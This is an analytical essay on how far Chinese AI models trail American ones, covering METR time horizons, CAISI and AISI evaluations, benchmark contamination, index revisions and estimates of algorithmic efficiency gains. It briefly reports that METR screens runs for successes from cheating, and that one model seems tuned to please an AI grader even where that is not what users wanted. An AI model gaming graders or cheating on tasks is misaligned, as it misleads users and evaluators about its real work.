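A percentage of tasks solved depends on how hard the chosen tasks are. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, converts its results into a length of time instead. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on every task, looks for successes that came from cheating, and fits a logistic curve, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve can be written as

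P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time that a person needs for the task and b is a measure of how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. For the 80% horizon, (t/h)^b has to equal 1/4. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to the task, so an engineer who already knew the project would often need less time.

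METR has measured few Chinese models. It added DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and some Qwen models that June, and Kimi K2 Thinking in November. Its log of updates up to May 2026 includes no GLM model and no Moonshot model after Kimi K2 Thinking. When METR moved to a larger task set, Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated 14 older models, none of them Chinese. The models at the centre of the 2026 forecasts, from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, all came out after the log ends.

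The intervals around METR's estimates have also become very wide. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The new set has 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on just five of those, and the other 26 have estimated times. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR therefore could not use these tasks to compare a Chinese model of Mythos's class precisely with Mythos itself.

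Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used METR's data to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla puts the lag at about 4.4 months, with the time horizon doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

If the horizon doubles every 5.5 months, a 4.4-month lag means the closed models' horizon is about 1.7 times as long. The top of Opus 4.5's interval is 4.3 times the bottom, a gap equal to nearly a year of progress at that rate. The uncertainty about one closely studied model is therefore more than twice the lag Mozilla wants to measure. Fitting a line through many models reduces this problem, but there are only a few Chinese models to fit.

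The doubling times are also sensitive to the choice of tasks. METR's own figure for models since 2023 fell from 165 days (5.4 months) with the old tasks to 131 days (4.3 months) with the new ones. If Mozilla's two rates both continued, open models would overtake closed ones in roughly 11 to 15 months, depending on whether the 4.4-month lag is how long ago closed models reached open models' current level or how long open models will take to reach closed models' current level. A few data points from 2025 can't support that forecast. They also don't represent China alone, because METR's data include an American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

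A lag of four to five months is still plausible, because tests with better coverage give similar figures. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran most of the models themselves on four tests of agents, two of which involve programming. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

### Running a cheaper model twice

Some people argue that these gaps hardly matter because Chinese models are cheap enough to run several times. If a model solves a task with probability p, and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

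r = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model with a 30% chance of completing a task would have a 51% chance (1 − 0.7²) of completing it at least once in two attempts, about as good as one attempt by a model with a 50% chance. *louismegatron's shortform*, on LessWrong, applies this formula to METR's older data, comparing pairs of models such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3. In most pairs, two runs of the Chinese model were enough to match the American one. The exception was Kimi K2 Thinking against Opus 4.5 at the 50% level.

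The formula works for one task with a known p. It fails when p is an average over many tasks, because some tasks are much harder for the model than others. If a model solves 30% of tasks every time and the other 70% never, a second attempt adds nothing. In general, a second attempt raises the success rate by

p̄ × (1 − p̄) − Var(p)

where p̄ is the average success rate and Var(p) is the variance of p between tasks. The simple formula leaves out the variance.

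METR's results show that the variance is large. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each of the mixed tasks, its average success rate would be 50%, and the simple formula would give 75% for two attempts. The true figure would be 58%, and more attempts could never raise it above 67%.

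After a reader raised this objection, louismegatron checked METR's results task by task and agreed that the method was flawed. According to the correction in *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, Kimi almost always fails beyond a certain task length, while the best American models sometimes succeed. louismegatron still reasonably expects repeated runs to help on tasks that both Kimi and the American models can do, but the gap matters least on those tasks.

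Someone also has to identify the correct attempt. Hidden tests do this on a benchmark, but a programmer choosing between two patches doesn't have them. If a model succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a task, and a check accepts every correct patch and one in five wrong ones, the first patch to pass will be correct with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 68%. Allowing more attempts doesn't raise this probability, because wrong patches also get more chances to pass. Agents can't be relied on to do the checking either, because poor self-checking often made them fail on SWE-Marathon.

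Chinese models aren't always cheaper. The full Terminal-Bench 4.0 evaluation cost $2,700 with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and $7,300 with Fable 5. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, released about six weeks after GLM-5.3, solved 58.2% of the tasks for $600.

### Work on real codebases

A program can pass its tests and still be so badly written that no one would want to maintain it. METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests do. A few newer benchmarks are meant to measure the quality that automatic tests miss.

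Cognition's FrontierCode measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept an agent's change. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reported the first results in June. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 37% on the broadest set of tasks and 3.8% on the hardest, while Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% and 13.4%. These results are consistent with Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them*, which in April described the American advantage in coding agents as large and apparently not closing.

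Kimi K3 closed most of that gap within weeks. On the broad set of FrontierCode 1.1, it scored 58.2%, against 59.6% for Opus 4.8 and 64.9% for Fable 5. Cognition published these scores when it announced that customers could use Kimi K3 in Devin, its coding agent. It also said the model was especially good at debugging because it ran the code instead of making assumptions. Cognition had a product to promote, but its scores still put Kimi K3 behind Fable 5.

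The team behind the web framework Ruby on Rails tests each model on 21 tasks, three times each. In September, Ruby on Rails (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 succeeded in 92% of its runs, Kimi K3 in 90%, and GLM-5.3 and Opus 4.8 in 79% each. GLM-5.2 had scored 67% in the August round. The tasks are short, with Fable 5.1 taking a median of 5.4 minutes per run, which helps explain why Kimi K3 was only one run out of 63 behind the leader here but solved only about 13% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

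Other results are less favourable to China. Senior SWE-bench sets tasks at the level of a senior engineer and also scores code quality. In July, Snorkel AI (2026) summed up Kimi K3's result on it as "last-gen performance at low cost". The makers of the programming language Kotlin updated their benchmark on 20 November, four weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. The top seven setups all used American models, with Opus 5.5 first at 75.3% (Kotlin, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro may not have been submitted, so its absence from the top seven doesn't prove that it is worse.

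An average score also doesn't show how reliable a model is. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task and its attempts are independent, it will solve 87.5% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 12.5% all three times. A company that lets agents change its software without supervision needs the second figure to be high. Snorkel AI and CodeAgentBench report both figures, but most published comparisons of Chinese and American models give only the average.

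Evidence from users is mostly anecdotal. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the combined tests that Cloutier and colleagues ran, but their firm, SemiAnalysis, still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this largely to the limits of benchmarks and partly to Anthropic's better tools. By contrast, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple to work with. But it suggests that GLM-5.3 is probably a narrower model than Fable, despite similar coding scores.

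Developers use Chinese models heavily. By Mozilla's count, Chinese companies built seven of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to hundreds of models. But traffic reflects price as well as quality, and OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all developers. From May to September 2025, closed models accounted for 96% of spending on models there.

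## Why estimates of the same gap disagree

DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about two months behind the American frontier on the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish and about eight months behind on the US government's tests. Most other estimates for Chinese models that year fall between these. Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests, and the rest from dates and from rules about what counts as catching up.

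The eight-month figure is from CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models for the US government. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), looks only at hacking and puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind. Epoch AI (2026) compares all open-weight models with closed ones and finds an average lag of four months. The most recent estimate is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, in which the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag in days.

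| Source | Date or period | Models compared | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | ECI | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | Benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
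| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Open-weight models and the first closed model with the same score | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro), 3.4 months (GLM-5.2) |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and closed models | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.5; GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Four tests of agents | 4.8 and 6 months |
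| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the first closed model with the same score | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days on 3 December |

These rows are not fully independent. Epoch AI produced two of them, and yaroslavvb and Raschka both worked from Artificial Analysis's test results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives another range of four to eight months, but takes it from external data. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives a longer figure, but as a forecast: the lag could become nine months if American chip controls and new defences against distillation slow the Chinese labs down.

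### One index, two averages

Epoch AI's two averages come from the same index but cover different periods. The seven-month average starts in 2023, and the four-month average starts in January 2026. Chinese models were notably further behind before July 2024, and only the seven-month average includes that period, which is probably when the 14-month maximum occurred. The difference between "Chinese" and "open-weight" explains little of the disagreement. A comparison of 17 benchmarks from the spring of 2026 found about the same lag for Chinese open-weight models as for open-weight models in general since July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1.

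Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (2026) also used the lenient rule, which counts a near tie as catching up, for its open-weight figure. It applied the rule to the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May. The stricter rule would add two months to the figure.

Much of the difference between CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch AI's estimate of four comes from how each organisation treats a near tie. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. That put it between two American models that were eight and five months older, GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, released the same week as Kimi K2.6, to be similar to GPT-5, and Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) had the two Chinese models within two points of each other.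 So CAISI and Epoch AI placed the best Chinese models of that April at nearly the same level.

### Public and private tests

The comparison of 17 benchmarks also separated the nine public ones from the eight private ones. The analysts applied the threshold method, with a threshold every five percentage points on most tests, and got about 110 gaps. Recent gaps were four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. In both groups the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two groups have no benchmarks in common, so a flaw in a single test can't have produced the trend in both.

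The obvious explanation for the longer gap on private tests is that developers of open-weight models train on public tests, or for them. Some of the difference may also come from how people run private tests. A developer that hosts its own model could keep the questions it receives, so testers with secret questions tend to rent Chinese models from other companies that promise not to store any data. Epoch AI does this for its private mathematics test, FrontierMath, and METR does it for time horizons. These hosts sometimes set a model up slightly wrong, which lowers its score. Such faults are hard to detect and would mostly lengthen the gap on private tests, by an unknown amount.

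Several of the private tests are not fully private either. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath material, and the puzzles in ARC-AGI's "semi-private" set pass through a company's servers each time someone tests its closed model. Any leak would help closed models and make the private gap look longer than it is. The private gap may also partly reflect subject matter, because all three benchmarks the analysts classed as reasoning tests were private.

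Few benchmarks cover every important model, so the analysts had to decide for each gap whether an untested model would have changed it. They let Claude Opus 4.7 make most of these decisions and overruled it in several cases. Some of the public scores came from the models' developers. These weaknesses make the four-month difference between public and private tests a rough figure, but most of the known biases would have to be large to account for all of it.

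### CAISI's eight months

CAISI's evaluation avoids the hosting problem, at least in part, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself on rented Nvidia chips. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. That check is useful, but GPQA's questions are short, so it would not reveal a fault that appears only after hours of work as an agent.

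CAISI combined the tests using the same kind of curve as the ECI, but gave every task the same slope. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

The individual results are much less uniform than the total suggests.

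| Test | Held out from developers? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | No | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| FrontierScience | No | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | No | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | No | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Yes | 44% | 60% | 78% |
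| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Yes | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but scored 14 to 17 points lower on the last three tests. CAISI weighted all five fields equally, so hacking and abstract puzzles made up two fifths of the total even though each had only one test. A tester who cared mostly about science and mathematics would have found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as good as a model from February.

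CAISI could therefore be accused of choosing tests on which Chinese models do badly. It is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls on chips, and it built two of the three tests with the large gaps. It keeps PortBench secret, so outsiders can't check that result. CAISI says it committed to its set of tests before seeing any results. That rules out picking tests to suit the outcome, but it doesn't show that the set was balanced.

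Another objection is to CAISI's test conditions. CAISI limited each attempt at a hacking or PortBench task to a million tokens, weighted by type, and each SWE-bench attempt to 500,000. It acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its instructions, harness and token limits. But the same limits applied to every model, and American models also scored lower. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI's scores for both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were about six points below the official ones, partly because CAISI averages the results differently. There is no sign that CAISI's harness handicapped DeepSeek in particular, although a shared harness can suit one model better than another.

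The best reason to believe the eight-month estimate is that other evidence agrees with it. Epoch AI's index ranks Kimi K2.6 just above GPT-5, and private benchmarks generally showed a lag of eight to ten months that spring.

### Training on the questions and training for the test

A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability when the questions and answers were in its training data, because the model may simply remember the answers. This is called contamination. It can happen unintentionally, since people copy published benchmarks across the web and labs train on web data.

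A lab can also build thousands of practice tasks that resemble a benchmark and use them for reinforcement learning, which Cloutier and colleagues point out is easy when the benchmark is public. The model never sees the benchmark's own questions and it learns a real skill, but that skill may be narrow. A model that has practised repairing Python libraries with good test suites may do worse on a company's undocumented billing system than its score suggests.

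Keeping a benchmark's questions secret prevents contamination, but developers can still train their models on similar tasks. A developer who knows that PortBench tasks require command-line programs in a new language can generate more of them without seeing any of CAISI's. The analysts who compared the 17 benchmarks suspect that this happens with private tests too. If so, the gap in real work is even longer than the gap on private tests, because the big American labs have more business customers and more varied data to learn from. The analysts call this speculation, and it's hard to test.

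New questions of the same kind can distinguish the two problems, because a model that memorised the old answers will do worse on them, while one that practised the format will do about as well as before. Detecting narrow practice requires a different kind of task. GLM-5.2 scored much lower on Terminal-Bench 3.0 than on 2.1, but the new tasks were also harder, so the drop doesn't show which problem it had.

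American labs also train for tests. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like, even where that isn't what the user wanted. Training for tests therefore shortens the measured lag only if Chinese labs do more of it or gain more from it.

Developers also choose which results to publish. The results DeepSeek chose made V4 Pro look about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which is where the two-month figure comes from. Of the 35 results Moonshot published for Kimi K3, scaling01 counted 30 on which it beat Claude Opus 4.8, 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Fable 5. Kimi K3 was therefore behind Fable 5 even on the results Moonshot chose.

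### Hacking, long tasks and users' votes

AISI's estimate ranges from four to seven months mostly because its tasks differ in length. Its short tests were 70 hacking problems, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

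DeepSeek V4 Pro showed the same pattern. It was five months behind on the short problems, but on the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. Still, with the same testers and the same models, the lag was two to three months longer on the longer tasks, which is consistent with the SWE-Marathon results for programming.

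Hacking was also a relative weakness of Kimi K3. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third in the world overall, comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave Kimi K3 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It turned none of them into an attack that runs the attacker's own code, while the best models did so for 20 on average. The two institutes could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so they compared Kimi K3 with versions the public could not use.

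Users' votes give yet another picture of the gap, but they can't show how many months long it is. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,482 points in the third week of November, slightly below its predecessor Kimi K3 at 1,488. Both were behind Claude Opus 4.6, which had 1,503 points despite being eight and a half months older than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5.2, also had 1,503, so nine months of work on Claude had made no difference to its score.

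### When an index changes its tests

Artificial Analysis updates its Intelligence Index every few months, replacing or adding tests. Each revision in 2026 changed the measured gap between Chinese and American models.

| 2026 | American model | Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5: 60 | Kimi K2.6: 54 | 6 |
| June, after a revision | GPT-5.5: 55 | Kimi K2.6: 43 | 12 |
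| July | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 |
| September, after a revision | Claude Fable 5: 50 | Kimi K3: 44 | 6 |
| November, after a revision | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 |

When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its scores in June, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 doubled, although neither model had changed. The September revision also doubled the gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Harder tests usually spread the leading models further apart, and new tests also remove the advantage of training for the old ones. In September, Artificial Analysis also added an office automation test on which Kimi K3 had ranked first in July, so the revisions were not simply biased against Chinese models.

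If a revision doubles the gap in points, the lag in months doesn't necessarily double, because the revision also changes the scores of the older American models used to measure the lag. Using the June version, yaroslavvb still found a lag of only 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In November, Artificial Analysis revised the index again, and three American labs released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The 18-point gap that Tom's Hardware reports therefore has at least two causes. It also depends on how long the model is allowed to reason. Fable 5.2 scores 65 at the longest reasoning setting but 62 at the next one down, the same as its American rivals, according to thezvi.

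Raschka avoided the revisions by using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. The index uses item response theory to put results from different tests on one scale, according to Artificial Analysis's *开放权重模型比较*. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 had 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323, about the level of Fable 5 in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 14 points above Ergo but 31 below Fable 5.2, so better American models must account for at least part of the wide gap in November.

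Kimi K3.1 Pro still looks close to the frontier when the gap is measured in months. Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score on 1 September, 93 days earlier, and the release of Fable 5.2 did not change that date. An 18-point gap and a three-month lag can therefore both accurately describe the same two models.

Raschka's figure is probably a little short, like any lag counted from the first model to reach a score. Fable 5 had not reached 337 points, so the frontier passed that level between 9 June and 1 September. The lag to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights was therefore between 64 and 148 days. Estimates also depend on the scale used. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind, or about three months, while scaling01 got 4.4 to 5.3 months from the ECI.

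### Which day counts

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October but did not publish the weights until 4 November. Raschka counts to the day the weights were published, which gives a gap of 64 days, while counting to the October release gives 52. The October date is the relevant one for a company that pays Moonshot to run the model, and the November date is relevant for a government worried about a model that nobody can withdraw. The 93-day figure comes from the same comparison, read a month later.

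The date chosen for the American model makes a bigger difference. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally by 24 February. If a Chinese lab matched the model on 1 January 2027, the lag would be 10.2 months counted from internal use, 8.8 months from the April announcement and 6.8 months from the public release of Fable 5 in June.

Cloutier and colleagues say it is not new for American labs to hold models back for safety testing. This weakens the argument that Chinese labs only seem to be catching up faster because of such delays. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as they assume, the wait until Fable 5 was 114 days. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these two cases are not evidence that delays have grown.

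Release delays still hide part of the American lead. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the compared scores earlier with private models. This was true for six weeks in early 2026, when Anthropic was using Mythos Preview but every public index still compared Chinese models with weaker American ones.

Chinese labs have unreleased models too, so the correction depends on the difference between the two delays:

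lag between finished models = lag between public releases + American delay − Chinese delay

If an American lab waits four months before releasing a model and a Chinese lab waits one, a public lag of three months means an actual lag of six. If both wait four months, the actual lag is also three. Outsiders know the American delay for a few models, such as GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, but no comparable dates have been published for the leading Chinese models, so outsiders can't calculate the actual lag.

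## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

How soon a Chinese lab can match a given American model depends partly on how much compute the lab has, and Chinese labs have fewer chips than their American rivals. But the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls every year, by a factor of between 2 and 20 according to most estimates. A lab with a tenth of the compute used to train the American model would have to wait more than three years to match it at a factor of 2, and about nine months at a factor of 20.

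### Effective compute

The efficiency gain is the factor by which better algorithms or data cut the training compute needed for a fixed capability. If a model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train last year and an equally good one takes 10²⁵ FLOP this year, the gain is 3. Multiplying a lab's actual compute by the gain gives its effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

A lab that trains with 10²⁵ FLOP this year therefore has 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, measured in last year's methods.

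Models trained with the same methods lie roughly on a rising straight line when capability is plotted against training compute on a logarithmic scale. A threefold efficiency gain shifts the line to the left, so every level of capability takes a third of the compute. A lab that keeps its compute constant also gets a better model.

The idea works less well when the saving comes from distillation, because a lab can only distil a capability that a stronger model already has. This limits the leading lab but not a lab that is catching up.

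### Two ways to estimate the yearly gain

The more direct method is to choose a score and find the least compute that any model had needed to reach it by each date. A line through the successive records shows how fast the requirement falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) applies this method to 12 scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, using models from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and by a factor of about 60 a year in an average that gave more weight to the scores with better data.

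Estimates for individual scores ranged from 2 times a year to 30,000 times a year. The highest is for a score that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, by the available estimates. That saving didn't come from a week of progress, so a single model that uses compute inefficiently can inflate the estimate. Leaving out Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1-405B, lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 but didn't change the median, which is the safer figure.

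As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth as much training compute as Qwen2.5-72B, which was released 7.5 months earlier, but did better. That corresponds to the compute needed falling by a factor of roughly 40 a year, although this is only one pair of models.

The fall probably looks faster than it was, because developers of later models had more opportunity to train for the benchmarks and because later models often reason at length before answering, which takes compute that is not counted in the training figure. Overall, Scher estimates that for a lab that is catching up, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

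He also predicted that by 29 September 2026, a model trained with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP would reach a score of 65. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached that score a year earlier with 20 times as much compute. Later revisions of the index make the prediction hard to check.

The other method is to fit a statistical model to compute, release date and capability together. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, used

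capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation includes models of different sizes trained with the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

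The frontier as a whole rose by 0.55 a year on the same scale, so better methods account for roughly half of the progress and more compute for the rest.

The estimate is very sensitive to k, which depends on only 12 models. The gain is 4× a year with k from the Llama 2 family and 20× a year with k from the Llama 3.1 family. Including the statistical uncertainty within each family widens the range to 1× to 50× a year.

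*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author, Anson Ho, measured capability by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token, instead of by test scores. For models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold each year, which was long the standard figure.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fits a similar statistical model to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It separates progress shared by all developers from the advantages of particular companies. Between the first and last parts of the period, the shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5, or about 3.5 a year. On a mathematics test the factor was 11,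 so the rate depends on the skill.

### Why the range is so wide

In a 2026 review of these estimates for Epoch AI, Ho put the efficiency gain at about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He based the figure on judgement rather than calculation, and wrote that it might change from day to day.

The simplest reason the range is so wide is a lack of data. Such a study needs each model's release date, capability score and training compute, and companies often don't publish the compute. Scher had to leave out OpenAI's o1, for example, because there is no good public estimate of its training compute.

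A bigger gap is that most studies count only pre-training compute, because almost no public data exist on how much post-training takes. Scher thinks this hardly matters for the models he studied, because post-training probably took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for most of them. But if post-training has grown as SemiAnalysis projected, a study that ignored it would greatly understate the compute used to train the models of 2026. Post-training has also produced large gains. Ho's review includes an estimate that the first reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have achieved.

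Another problem is that the simplest statistical models assume all labs have equally good methods at any one time. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that labs' methods differ in quality, and that this probably influences how much data and compute each lab uses. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, the model attributes some of the methods' effect to data, and its estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If labs with better methods use less data because they need less, the estimate is too high. In one simulation with true progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

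Whitfill suspects that the 2024 paper's estimate was too high. Its model implied that loss falls slowly as data increases, with an exponent of 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so it could be about nine times too high. Because the rate is the logarithm of the yearly gain, correcting it would shrink a gain of 3 times a year to about 1.13 times. Whitfill calls this a first-pass calculation and says that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, so it is better read as a warning than as an estimate. Ho, whose work Whitfill was criticising, called the objection potentially devastating.

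Ho still thinks efficiency probably improves severalfold each year, because different methods give similar estimates. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on a general knowledge test. Comparisons like this imply a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. For image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimated that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year.

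A rate of 10 times a year is harder to believe over a long period. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times as efficient. The two designs don't look different enough for that. Two main explanations could account for such large measured gains, and they have different consequences for a lab with less compute.

### Gains that grow with scale

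One explanation is that some methods save more compute the larger the training run is. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with older and newer designs and comparing how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. This avoids Whitfill's objection because the researchers chose the compute and the methods themselves.

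Most of the improvements since 2017 were small. Based on separate tests of each, four well-known design changes should together have cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.4. Making all four at once cut it by a factor of only 1.3. One likely reason is that removing a single part from a modern design does extra damage, because the remaining parts no longer work well together.

The large exception was the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which means its advantage grew about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. On the graph of capability against compute, the transformer's line is steeper than the LSTM's, so the gap widens as compute increases. Ho and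 colleagues' formula can't represent this because it lets b change over time but keeps the slope k fixed.

The other gain that grows with scale was a 2022 correction to how labs divide compute between model size and training text. It made almost no difference at 10²⁰ FLOP but reduces the compute needed nearly tenfold at the largest scale in the study. In the November 2025 version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues combined these results and extrapolated them to about 10²³ FLOP. They estimated that the compute needed fell by a factor of 6,930 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.23 per year. Gains that grow with scale made up 89% of that reduction, measured logarithmically. The 2024 paper had credited the transformer with only about a fifth of all progress.

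If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas came from a few old ones whose benefits kept growing. If a lab trained the same transformer design every year and only increased the compute, its efficiency would appear to rise by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with the previous year's transformer.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the same results to estimate how much efficiency would have improved without the growth in compute. From 2017 to 2025, algorithmic progress cut the compute needed by a factor of 21,400 (3.5 per year) for the largest training runs as they grew, but only 155 (1.9 per year) for a run fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to the transformer, which labs can't repeat.

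Gains that grow with scale favour labs with large training runs. Suppose one lab has ten times the compute of another, and both adopt a method that triples the smaller run's effective compute but multiplies the larger run's by six. The ratio between their effective compute then rises from 10 to 20, so publishing the method would not close the gap.

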